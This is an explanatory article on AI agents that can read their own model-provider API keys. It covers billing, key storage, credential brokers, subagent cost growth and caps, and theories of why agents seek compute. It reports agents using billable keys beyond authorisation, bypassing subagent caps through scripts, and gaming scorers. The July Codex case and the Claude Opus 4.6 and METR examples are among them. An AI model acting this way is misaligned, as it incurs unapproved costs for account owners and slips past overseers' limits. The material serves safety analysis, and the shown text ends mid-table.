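# AI agents that hold keys to their own model provider and can buy more compute

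## What does an agent hold when it holds a key to its own model provider?

A developer asks a coding agent to caption 2,000 photographs, and the agent sends each one to a model hosted by OpenAI, using a key that bills the developer's account. If the agent can read that key, it can write a script that uses it to send two million requests, or copy the key to another machine and use it there.

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on the model's output between calls. Most people who run agents rent the model by the request from a provider such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. The provider issues them an API key, a secret string that lets a program call the model and identifies the account to bill. Agents also hold other credentials, such as those for code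 repositories or databases, but the model key is unusual because the agent can use it to buy more of the model calls it runs on.

### How a request reaches the model

A hosted model runs on the provider's machines and does nothing between requests. When a request arrives, the provider runs the model on the text in it, which is called inference, and returns the output. The model seems to work continuously because a harness keeps calling it. The harness is an ordinary program, usually running on the developer's laptop or a rented server. It sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model's output is either an answer or a tool call, such as a shell command. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back for the next step. A model instance is one running conversation of this kind, with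 its own context and bill.

Some harnesses cap this loop. *Securing your agent*, TomTom's guide for developers who build agents on its maps, describes a toolkit that allows ten model calls per turn by default. The toolkit does not limit how many turns someone starts.

Each request includes the key, which OpenAI's API reference says to send in a header after the word "Bearer". The provider will generally serve anyone who has the key. TomTom points out that most model providers don't let customers restrict a key to one website, as they can with a map key, so a model key that leaks from a web page works from anywhere. The same key also gives access to services that a chat application never needs, including file uploads and large batch jobs.

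### Tokens, prices and bills

Providers sell inference by the token, a unit of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Providers set separate prices for input tokens, which are everything the harness sends, and output tokens, which are everything the model generates. Output includes the reasoning that many models produce before they answer. The developer pays for this reasoning even though it does not appear in the answer text, so a one-line reply can cost more than its length suggests.

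Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's strongest generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's price list has GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, and GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-6 models listed, at $0.10 and $0.50. Unless someone has restricted its key to particular models, an agent with an OpenAI key can choose between models whose prices differ by a factor of 100.

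A single modest session is cheap. Anthropic's *Pricing* works through an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5:

- 50,000 input tokens at $5 per million cost $0.25.
- 15,000 output tokens at $25 per million cost $0.375.
- An hour of runtime on Anthropic's agent-hosting service costs $0.08, for a total of $0.705.

At Fable 5.2's prices the same tokens would cost $1.00. Providers also discount recently processed input that they have kept in a cache, which saves agents a good deal of money because the harness keeps resending the same history. The total in Anthropic's example falls to $0.525 if 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache. Actual costs vary too much to budget from this example, though. TomTom warns that one chat turn can cost a thousand times as much as another, depending on how much text goes through it.

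Developers pay for model use in two ways. A subscription charges a flat fee for a usage allowance, and a user who runs out waits for the allowance to reset or buys more. A metered API charges for every token. OpenAI runs separate billing systems for ChatGPT and its API, according to its *Managing billing for ChatGPT and the API platform*, so a developer who has used up a ChatGPT allowance can still have a working API key on the same machine.

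Claude Code accepts both a subscription login and an API key billed at metered rates. Anthropic's *Manage API key environment variables in Claude Code* explains that a key in the machine's environment takes priority over the login, so a developer can pay metered rates while logged in to a plan that would have covered the work. Anthropic describes this as intentional because it lets developers choose how to authenticate, but it also means that a leftover key can change who pays.

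New OpenAI API accounts are prepaid. The developer buys credit, $10 by default and $5 at minimum, and requests draw it down. An agent with the key may be able to spend more than that first purchase. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* says automatic recharge is on by default during setup. When the balance drops below a threshold, OpenAI charges the developer's card for more credit. The developer can set a monthly limit on these purchases, but that limit does not restrict the use of credit already in the account. Access can also continue for a while after the credit runs out, leaving a negative balance, and OpenAI tells customers not to treat the balance as an instant cutoff.

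### Where the key sits

An agent that can run commands can do harm with them, so developers often confine it to a container, a restricted computing environment with its own view of files, running programs and network. The agent can generally read what is inside the container, so whether it can read the key depends on where the developer put the key.

The key is usually stored in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. OpenAI's key is conventionally named `OPENAI_API_KEY`. Keys are also often stored in a `.env` file, a plain text file of names and values that an application reads at startup. In its quickstart, OpenAI tells developers to store the key in a text file on their computer and export it as an environment variable. It recommends environment variables for safety because keys written into source code leak when the code does. This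 is sensible protection against outsiders, but it does little against a program already running on the machine with the developer's access rights.

File permissions have the same weakness. *Managing Secrets*, from the container software company Docker, describes a `.env` file that stores the model key for Docker's own agent in plain text. Only the file's owner can open it, but an agent running under the owner's account can open it too.

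Agents also often start other programs to run tests, install packages or execute a script they have just written. Each of these child processes receives a copy of its parent's environment by default. Bernstein's *Environment variable isolation*, the documentation of a small open-source tool for running coding agents, says that without a filter each agent would inherit "every API key the operator has loaded". OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a filter of this sort in Codex, a setting that controls which variables reach the programs Codex launches. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026), the default is to pass on every variable except those with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names.

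Filtering environment variables does not stop a child process from reading the key from a `.env` file. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026) reports that scripts written by a Codex session did this in July 2026. A script that has the key can call the provider directly, and the harness may record only that the script ran.

The alternative is to keep the key out of the container altogether, in a service that adds it to requests on their way to the provider. Such a service is a credential broker. The two arrangements look like this:

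```
Key inside:
  [container: agent, harness, KEY] ---> provider

Key outside:
  [container: agent, harness, placeholder] ---> [broker: KEY] ---> provider
```

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a working setup in which an agent can use a key without holding it. A proxy on the host machine intercepts each request that leaves the container, looks up the matching credential and overwrites the authentication header before forwarding the request. Inside the container, the agent finds only a dummy value such as `proxy-managed`. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment recommends the same pattern. The agent then has no key to copy to another machine, but it can still spend money, because the account pays for any requests the proxy doesn't refuse.

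Keys are common inside containers mostly because that is the default. The harness has to authenticate its requests to the model provider, and it normally runs inside the container. Claude Code runs inside the boundary in every isolation setup that Anthropic's guide covers. Listen Labs' *We lied to our Claude Code agent*, a company's account of its own system, gives practical reasons for this. Running the agent loop outside and passing its commands in would have meant rebuilding the built-in tools and the handling of subagents, which are other model instances that an agent starts for parts of its task. The company would also have had to save and replay state, and each of hundreds of tool calls would have taken about a tenth of a second longer.

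These are reasons to put the harness in the container, but not the key, since a broker can serve a harness inside. But a developer who moves the harness in and supplies its key in the usual way also puts the key there. Keys also get in by accident. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials.

### A key compared with a copy of the model

A key lets an agent send requests to a model and receive its output, but the model's weights stay with the provider. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and they are the model once loaded onto suitable hardware, so holding them is very different from holding a key.

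| | API key | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the hardware | The provider | Whoever holds the copy, on machines they own, rent or have broken into |
| Who sees the traffic | The provider; Anthropic by default retains Fable traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring | The holder, and possibly the owner of the machines |
| Who can cut it off | The provider, or the account owner by revoking the key | Whoever controls the machines, their power or their network connection |
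| What it costs to continue | The price per token, at the expense of the account behind the key | Hardware and electricity, or rent for both |

The third row probably matters most. OpenAI says that revoking a key takes effect within a few seconds. Providers can also lose or suspend a whole service. According to Anthropic's announcements, customers had no access to Claude Fable 5 for a period, and access was later restored. An agent that runs on a key depends on someone else's machines to serve it and someone else's account to pay for it. An agent with a copy of the weights would need neither the provider nor the key, but running a large model would take a good deal of specialised hardware, and people or money to keep it running.

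Someone still has to notice a problem before revoking the key, and even a provider that can see the traffic may be unable to tell an agent's unapproved script from the application that normally uses the same key. A key also gives the agent immediate access to a frontier model, with no hardware to find and no setup, so for a short burst of work it is more convenient than running its own model.

### Being able to spend and being permitted to spend

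When a request arrives, the provider checks that the key is valid and that the account has credit and is within its limits, but it cannot check whether anybody wanted the request.

An agent is *able* to spend if it, or a process it starts, can send a request that the provider will accept and bill. It is *permitted* to spend if whoever is responsible for the account has agreed to spending for that purpose, up to some amount. A valid key shows that the agent is able to spend, but is at best weak evidence that it is permitted to. One reply to *My codex session hit its subscription limit* said of the July case that "access to a billable credential was effectively treated as authority to incur cost".

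Claude Code can use an API key without asking the user to approve it. According to Anthropic's documentation, in an interactive session the program asks once whether to use a key it finds in the environment. In non-interactive mode, which developers use for scripts and unattended runs, it uses the key whenever one is present, with the same ability to spend. Docker treats supplying a credential and approving its use as separate steps, at least for add-ons from outside the company. Its approvals list the internet domains that may receive the key, but don't limit how much can be spent with it.

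A key in an application's `.env` file is there for the application, and leaving it within an agent's reach, however careless, does not authorize the agent to spend money on something else. Another reply in the forum thread came close to arguing that it does, calling the July incident user error. The reply seems right that the developer should have been more careful, but that doesn't amount to permission. The case is harder when the developer issued the key for the task and told the agent to keep going until the work was complete, because the developer then approved the purpose without saying how much the agent could spend.

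Three different things can look identical on a billing page: wasteful spending, unauthorised use, and an agent sustaining itself beyond human control. An agent spends wastefully if it uses the key it was given for the job it was given, but spends far more than the job is worth. Its use is unauthorised if the key was intended for something else, even if the sum is small and the work is good. Sustaining itself beyond human control is a much larger claim. It requires the agent to keep paying for its own inference and to keep running after the people responsible would have stopped it, and a $500 bill is not evidence of either.

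## How does an agent start more model instances, and how fast does the cost grow?

An agent can start more model instances by using its harness's subagent feature, using a similar feature that runs on the provider's servers, writing a script that calls the API, or launching a second copy of the agent program. Somebody pays for the new instance in every case, but the methods differ in what the instance inherits and when it stops.

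| Route | Context at the start | Permissions | Who pays | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent in the harness | A task description, or a copy of the parent's conversation | Mostly the parent's | The parent's account | With the session, though the harness can often resume it |
| Subagent on the provider's servers | As much of the conversation as the parent passes on | The parent's tools | The account behind the original request | With the run |
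| Script that calls the API | Only what the script sends | Whatever the machine allows the script | The account behind whichever key the script uses | When the script stops |
| Second copy of the agent program | A prompt and the project's files | Its own settings, inside any container around it | The account behind the login or key it finds | When its own task ends or someone stops it |

### Subagents in the harness

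In Claude Code, the model starts a subagent by calling a tool named Agent with a written description of the task. The harness opens a new conversation, runs the usual loop in it and passes the subagent's final report back to the parent. According to Anthropic, the subagent does not see the parent's conversation. It gets the task description, its own standing instructions, a snapshot of the code repository's state and, usually, the project's instruction files. The exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far. By default, Claude can start forks on its own.

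A subagent mostly inherits its parent's permissions. A developer can give it fewer tools or a stricter permission mode, but if the main conversation runs in a mode that skips approval prompts, Claude Code ignores the stricter mode and runs the subagent in the parent's. The subagent doesn't need its own key because the harness sends its requests, which count toward the same usage limits as the parent's.

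Codex works similarly. According to OpenAI, its subagents inherit the parent's sandbox policy, which limits what their commands can reach, and any permission changes the user made during the session. They also inherit the policy on environment variables, according to luna-shi's reading of the source code in *Codex Source Dive (III)*. A subagent's commands can therefore probably read any key that the parent's commands can.

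In Claude Code's non-interactive mode, a background subagent can keep running after the instance that started it stops, and it then reports to the main conversation. A subagent can also leave a shell command running after its turn ends. Claude Code keeps subagents' transcripts for 30 days by default and can use them to resume subagents after a restart. Codex records which thread (its term for one agent's conversation) started which, and luna-shi describes how it uses this record to restore the whole tree of threads when the user resumes a session. But all of these instances still depend on the harness, and nothing calls the model for them if nobody resumes the session.

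### Subagents on the provider's servers

OpenAI also runs subagents on its own machines, through a beta API feature available for several models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. When a developer sends a single request with the feature turned on, the model can start subagents, which can start their own. OpenAI says they all share the request's model and tools, and each parent chooses how much of its conversation to pass on. OpenAI bills all of this usage to the key in the original request, which no agent needs to see.

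This means the developer's program no longer has to coordinate anything, but the developer has less control. The program receives a record of each new subagent, but OpenAI encrypts the messages in which agents assign each other work. A setting that otherwise caps the number of tool calls does not work with the feature. The tree of agents still ends when its run does. Over an ordinary web connection, the response is complete once every active agent has finished or is waiting for the developer's program to run a tool.

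OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes a service that moves the Codex harness onto OpenAI's servers, with optional subagents. A developer can resume earlier sessions there. According to OpenAI's *Observability and usage*, the service also records token use for the main agent and its subagents, so the developer can see afterwards where the tokens were used.

### Scripts and second copies

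A script needs very little beyond the key to start more model instances. An agent can take code like OpenAI's published samples and wrap it in a loop. Each new instance has only the context the script sends, and it can't run commands unless the script runs them for it. The new instances can be billed to a different account from the agent's. In the July case described above, the Codex session ran on a subscription and its scripts used a metered key.

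The script can keep running after the conversation that produced it ends, as long as its machine or container stays up. The harness's caps on subagents do not apply because the script's requests never pass through the harness. A script could also enable server-side subagents in each request, so that every pass through its loop starts another tree of subagents.

A sandbox can stop an agent's scripts from starting more model instances. Codex, for example, runs commands without network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Codex*, so a script can't reach the API until someone allows it. But a user who turns on unrestricted network access to install packages also lets scripts reach the API.

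The agent can also start another copy of its own program from the command line by running `claude -p` or `codex exec` with a prompt. The new copy looks for credentials in the same places as any other copy. OpenAI says Codex keeps its login in a file named `auth.json` or in the operating system's keychain. A Codex copy uses a ChatGPT plan or API credits, depending on how the user signed in.

The copy takes its permissions from its own settings and command-line options, so the parent could start it with approval prompts turned off. A container around the parent would still confine the copy. The copy is also a new session, so it starts its own count of subagents.

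### Delegation without a request

Subagents were already a common feature of coding tools when Codex gained them in March 2026. Willison (2026) listed documentation for them in seven tools, including Claude Code and Cursor. That spring, OpenAI wrote in *Subagents* that Codex "doesn't spawn subagents automatically" and should use them only when the user explicitly asks. The rule was still in the June version.

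That changed with GPT-5.6, which became generally available on 9 July 2026. Vaughan's *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* reports that GPT-5.6's highest setting, Ultra, starts subagents without being asked and uses two to three times as many tokens as the base model. Ultra runs on the server-side feature described above, according to OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026). OpenAI considers the model good at judging when to start subagents and how many, but recommends telling it when subagents are worth the extra tokens.

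According to OpenAI's documentation from September 2026, Codex at its Ultra setting delegates to subagents unprompted when parallel work would make a task notably faster or better. At other settings, it delegates when the user, the project's instruction file or a skill (a reusable set of instructions) calls for it. So a line that someone else wrote in a shared repository can cause Codex to start subagents the user never asked for. Subagents inherit their parent's reasoning level unless a setting or the request that starts them specifies another, so the subagents of an Ultra agent may also delegate unprompted.

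Claude Code has no such rule about explicit requests. Claude delegates whenever a task matches a subagent's description, with "no prompting required", according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*. Subagents could not start further subagents until version 2.1.172, in June 2026, according to claudefa.st. By default, they can now form up to three layers below the main conversation.

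### The arithmetic of a tree

Nesting matters because it makes the number of instances grow exponentially. Suppose every instance starts b children, and this continues for d generations below the first instance. Generation k then has b^k members, and for any b above 1 the total is:

```
N = 1 + b + b^2 + ... + b^d = (b^(d+1) - 1) / (b - 1)
```

If each instance starts three more (b = 3) and this repeats for five generations (d = 5), the generations have 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243 members, for a total of 364 instances. About two thirds of them are in the last generation. The total would be 121 with one generation fewer and 1,093 with one more.

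To price the tree, take an instance that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 over its whole life. When GPT-5.6 came out, its largest model, Sol, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The instance would have cost $1.00 for input and $0.60 for output, or $1.60, and the tree $582. Prices have changed a good deal since then:

| Model | Input / output, per million tokens | One instance | 364 instances |
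|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol at launch | $5 / $30 | $1.60 | $582 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol after price cuts | $4 / $20 | $1.20 | $437 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.03 | $11 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.60 | $218 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3.00 | $1,092 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $1.20 | $437 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $3.00 | $1,092 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $2.40 | $874 |

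This tree costs over 60% less with GPT-6 Sol than it did with GPT-5.6 Sol at launch. Adding one more generation of instances would cancel that saving, because 1,093 instances of GPT-6 Sol cost $656. OpenAI also charges more for long-context requests. At Astra's long-context rates of $20 and $75, each instance would cost $5.50 and the original tree would cost $2,002.

Real trees are less regular, and the cost per instance depends heavily on how much context each child receives. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a Codex user compared two overnight runs in August 2026 on machines with the same setup. Ultra started 360 subagents from a long conversation on one machine and 352 from a new session on the other. The run with the long conversation consumed 2.6 times as much usage.

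Another user traced this to a default in Codex that gives each child the parent's retained history. Evidence from two machines is weak, but the explanation is plausible, since every child would have had to process that history. Caching should reduce the cost of such copies. Anthropic says that a fork costs less than a fresh subagent when the task needs the same context, because the fork's first request reuses the parent's cache.

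The comparison also suggests that 364 instances is realistic, although the post does not give the number of generations. Another user, whose case a later section covers, reported 826 child tasks.

### What each cap bounds

Harnesses limit trees in several ways, and their defaults differ widely:

| | Layers below the main agent | Subagents running at once | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 | No limit on the number of subagents |
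| Codex, June 2026 | 1 | 6 | Optional token budget |
| Codex, September 2026 | No setting listed | Adjustable | Optional token budget |
| OpenAI's server-side subagents | No fixed limit | 3 | No fixed limit on the number of subagents |

A depth cap limits d in the formula, which stops exponential growth, but it doesn't limit b. OpenAI warned in June that raising Codex's limit above one layer could turn broad instructions into "repeated fan-out", increasing token use and making costs less predictable.

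Even a single layer can be very wide, though. The same documentation describes an experimental feature that reads a spreadsheet file and starts one subagent per row. A 2,000-row file would produce 2,000 subagents at a depth of one. At $1.60 each, they would cost $3,200, more than five times as much as the five-generation tree.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, allows five layers of sub-agents by default and up to five active children per agent, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. If every agent started five children, the tree would have 3,906 instances. But the limit applies only to active children, so a parent can replace those that finish, and the total could go higher.

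**Concurrency.** A cap on how many subagents run at once limits the rate of spending. Suppose each instance takes ten minutes and costs $1.20, the figure for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Code's limit of 20 then allows 120 instances an hour, or $144. OpenAI's server-side subagents run three at a time by default, which would allow 18 an hour, or $21.60 at the same cost per instance. The tree of 364 would cost $437 under either cap, but it would take about 20 hours with the lower cap and about three with the higher one, so the lower cap gives someone more time to notice.

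Claude Code's limit also has gaps. When Claude tries to start a subagent beyond the limit, the harness returns an error with an instruction not to retry. But resuming a finished subagent doesn't trigger the check, and the limit is off in sessions that use a mode called ultracode.

In practice, developers bound the total number of tokens with a single budget shared by the whole tree of instances. They could also do it by combining a depth cap, a cap on how many children each instance may ever start, and a cap on each instance's tokens. The concurrency limits above don't bound the total, because they count only the instances running at the moment.

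Codex gained a token budget in June 2026. rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*, defined it as a limit on the total tokens used by all the agent threads in one run. Once they reach it, Codex aborts their turns. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, considers it essential to understand this budget before letting Codex delegate proactively.

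The budget counts weighted tokens. By default, input and output tokens both count in full, so a limit of 500,000 is enough for two of the instances priced above, at 220,000 tokens each. If the developer sets the input weight to one tenth, each instance uses 40,000 weighted tokens and the same limit allows twelve.

Neither weighting matches the actual cost very well. At the current prices in the table above, output costs five times as much as input, so an input weight of 0.2 would make the budget roughly proportional to the bill. A limit of 500,000 would then allow about $5 of spending on GPT-6 Sol or $25 on GPT-6 Astra, and less if much of the input came from the cache.

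The run can still go somewhat over its budget, because Codex adds a response's tokens to the ledger only when the response is complete, and it lets threads finish responses they have already started. *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) therefore calls the limit a soft boundary. If six threads were each writing a 20,000-token response when the budget ran out, the run could exceed it by about 120,000 output tokens. That would cost $1.20 on GPT-6 Sol, which seems tolerable.

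It's important that agents share one budget, because if each has its own, the total they can spend grows with the number of agents. A tree of 364 instances with $2 each could spend $728. In Docker's agent program, agents that refer to the same named budget share its limit on cost, tokens or time.

The main weakness of all these caps is that they apply only within one session. The Codex ledger doesn't record requests sent by a script, and a second copy of Codex with the same settings would start with a full budget. To cover all four routes, a limit has to be enforced where all the requests arrive, either at the provider or at a proxy in front of it.

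### What a ban on subagents would cost

Developers can turn subagents off with a setting in Codex or by blocking the Agent tool in Claude Code. But subagents are useful, probably most of all for tasks that involve a lot of reading. OpenAI recommends them for exploring code, running tests and summarizing, and gives the example of splitting up a document of several million tokens. Each subagent works through its part and returns a summary. This keeps logs and search results out of the main conversation, where too many of them can make the model less reliable. OpenAI advises against using subagents when each step depends on the one before, or when they would all be changing the same files.

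Subagents don't usually save money, but they can reduce the number of input tokens. If an agent reads ten log files of 20,000 tokens each, one after another in its main conversation, the harness resends the earlier files at every step, and the input adds up to 1.1 million tokens. Ten subagents that each read one file would take in about 200,000 tokens in total, plus their instructions.

Caching removes most of that difference. If resent tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the single-agent run costs as much as 290,000 tokens at full price. The subagents' instructions and extra steps could easily use up the remaining saving, and OpenAI says that subagent workflows use more tokens than comparable runs with one agent. In return, the developer gets a shorter main conversation, and the subagents read the ten files at the same time.

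There is also a safety argument for keeping the built-in subagent feature. If developers banned it, an agent with a shell and a readable key could still start model instances from a script, which would be harder for developers to see. Claude Code lists running subagents and limits how many Claude can start. In auto mode, where a classifier stands in for the user's approval, Claude Code also reviews a subagent's work before delivering the report. Developers can keep these safeguards and still restrict the feature, for example by allowing only one layer of subagents, assigning them a cheaper model and telling the agent not to delegate unless the user asks.

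## Why would an agent seek more compute, and what harm could follow?

Researchers have proposed two reasons an agent might seek more compute. The older one, instrumental convergence, is that more resources help with almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to pursue them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the agents that four AI companies use internally, proposes a newer one, which is that training rewards models for finishing tasks under compute limits, and extra compute helps them finish.

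An agent that wants compute for one task should stop getting more when the task is over, but an agent with a lasting use for compute might not.

### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One is a drive to acquire resources. The argument goes roughly like this:

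1. An agent has a goal and takes the actions that it expects to serve the goal best.
2. Most goals require physical and computational resources, and having more of them usually allows a better result.
3. Acquiring resources therefore serves the goal, and the agent adopts it as a subgoal.
4. None of this depends on what the goal is, so agents with very different goals will share the subgoal.
5. Unless the goal itself gives weight to other people's interests, the agent has no reason to spare them.

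*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to break into computers, because it needs computing power to choose its moves, and a reason to rob banks, because money would buy it chess books and tutors. It also has a reason to copy itself and spread the copies out, because losing one then matters less. A model key would give such a robot computing power without a break-in.

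By the same argument, though, an agent of this kind would also try to get the same result from fewer tokens, because Omohundro expects agents to improve their algorithms and use energy and storage efficiently.

Step 1 needs its own defence because it isn't obvious that an AI system must pursue goals consistently. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that inconsistency is wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy. A system that can modify itself would have a reason to remove such flaws, and would end up behaving as if it maximised expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probability. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes expected-utility maximisation in his proofs but is sceptical of this kind of argument for it.

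### The power-seeking theorems

Later work tried to prove that this holds for almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) showed that in certain environments, most reward functions, which assign a number to each state the agent can be in, make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open.

The proof works by counting. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives a simple example from the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he can reach either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple. Two of them give the ghost the highest value, and going right is best under the other four. If going right led to 99 outcomes instead of two, it would be best under 99 out of every 100 assignments.

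Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the definition as:

```
Power(s, γ) = ((1 - γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s, γ) - R(s) ]
```

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted by the factor γ. Subtracting R(s), the reward for being in s, leaves only the reward the agent can still collect. E averages over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

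This might apply to compute. An agent that runs out of credit can do nothing more, like Pac-Man after a ghost catches him, but another $20 would keep many outcomes within its reach.

The first theorems assumed that agents choose optimally, which real ones don't. Turner and Tadepalli require only that the decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to death corresponds to n separate settings that lead to survival, at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. A procedure that always makes the same choice doesn't qualify, but general-purpose agents are useful largely because people can point them at different tasks.

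### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Most of the philosophical objections are about the move from "resources would help" to "the agent will go and get them". Thorstad finds this move in the best-known statement of instrumental convergence, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as resources, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
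- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Extra compute easily satisfies Goal Realization. But Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would also help with most people's goals, and few of them try to become one because the attempt takes time and will probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way. It would be just as irrational for a coding agent that has to rename a variable to find a key and write a script to use it, because that would only delay the result.

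Gallow also tests the claim formally, by supposing that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Given any two options, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more, it is weakly biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires (at least in many simple decisions), and towards options that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

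The bias towards having later choices is the most relevant to compute, and it resembles Turner and colleagues' result. Suppose an agent can take today's prize or wait and choose one of nine others, and the strengths of its desires for the ten prizes are drawn independently from the same distribution. Today's prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so it usually waits. More credit often keeps choices open in a similar way. But Gallow warns against equating this bias with self-preservation. For example, if surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice, and declining to play ends the game, the bias favours playing.

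Thorstad has three objections to the theorems themselves:

- They are mainly about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.
- The result depends on how one counts states. Replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless ones, in which the agent counts sheep forever, and the same theorem says that most reward functions favour going there. If a sensible agent would treat all those states as alike, counting states was never a good guide to what it would do about shutdown.
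- Counting the possible variants of a goal doesn't tell us which variant a given agent has.

The last of these seems the most serious for today's agents. Developers don't draw a model's goals at random, so the proportion of possible goals that favour more compute matters less than which goals training produces. Turner and Tadepalli partly concede this in a footnote, where they write that a trained model need not pursue the reward used to train it.

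Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means for something to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support that version.

Tarsney defends a weaker version. He concludes that power is a convergent goal in some sense, but that this often predicts little, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, whether $100 of API credit gives an agent more power than access to a company's private code depends on what the agent is trying to do. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A prepaid API account is far from that, so his result gives little reason to expect today's agents to take compute for its own sake.

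### Finishing the task

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its account of motive doesn't need any assumption about randomly drawn goals, because it starts from how developers train and use models. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the presenter Rob Wiblin explains it along these lines:

1. Developers reinforce attempts that succeed at a task, or that appear to.
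2. They usually limit the compute a model can use, both in tests and in ordinary work.
3. More compute makes success more likely.
4. An agent that takes extra compute is therefore more likely to get the approval that training has taught it to pursue.

Wiblin calls this the main reason models in mid-2026 might start unauthorised agents. His example is a task in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use GPT-3.5 through an account that turned out to have no credit. Opus wrote in its reasoning that the scorer checked only the outputs, and it found a free model online to use instead, which required no plan beyond completing the task.

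METR's *Progress Report* (2026) supports this explanation. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. "Overreach" includes acquiring or using resources that nobody meant the agent to have. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, came to a similar view of several incidents from the summer of 2026, which the next section covers. According to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (IST, 2026), the agents appeared focused on completing the task at hand, or seeming to complete it, rather than on any broader goal. Task difficulty seemed to contribute to the incidents.

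These incidents are better evidence about current agents than the theorems are, but METR drew them from published reports, companies' private disclosures and its own tests, so they leave out whatever nobody noticed. An agent that accumulated resources carefully would be less likely to appear among them than one that cheated crudely on a test. The incidents also don't establish that compute limits in training cause the behaviour.

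Agents that face limits might learn to economise instead of seeking more compute. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent tasked with publishing an iPhone app. Partway through, without being asked, it reorganised its own work to cut its running costs by a factor of ten.

Thorstad is doubtful for a different reason. He argues that language models understand instructions too well to pursue a badly stated goal regardless of the harm. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent does when a task is going badly, and METR's agents did knowingly go beyond what their users intended. But Thorstad is arguing against Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and METR found nothing close to that.

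The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Omohundro's first three steps apply even to an agent whose only goal is to finish a task by Friday. METR's account adds a reason to think that real agents have such goals, but it does not include a goal that lasts beyond the task.

A developer could test whether agents have a lasting tendency to acquire compute. If they take extra compute only when a task is hard and the budget is tight, METR's account is enough to explain the behavior. If they also take it with plenty of budget left, or keep it after finishing, they probably have such a tendency. The test wouldn't work for open-ended tasks such as "keep this service running" or "earn as much as you can", because more compute can always help with them. An agent that cared only about such a task could therefore behave much like Omohundro's chess robot.

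METR's account also implies that reaching a spending limit can give an agent a reason to look for another key. The Codex session in the July case fits this, since it had hit its subscription limit. Limits are still worth having, but they work less well if the agent has access to a second key.

### Four harms, and what each requires

The harm an agent could do with extra compute ranges from an unexpected bill to much worse outcomes, which require much more than a key.

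| Harm | What it takes beyond a readable key | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| A bill nobody approved | An account with credit or a working card | The account's limits, or revoking the key |
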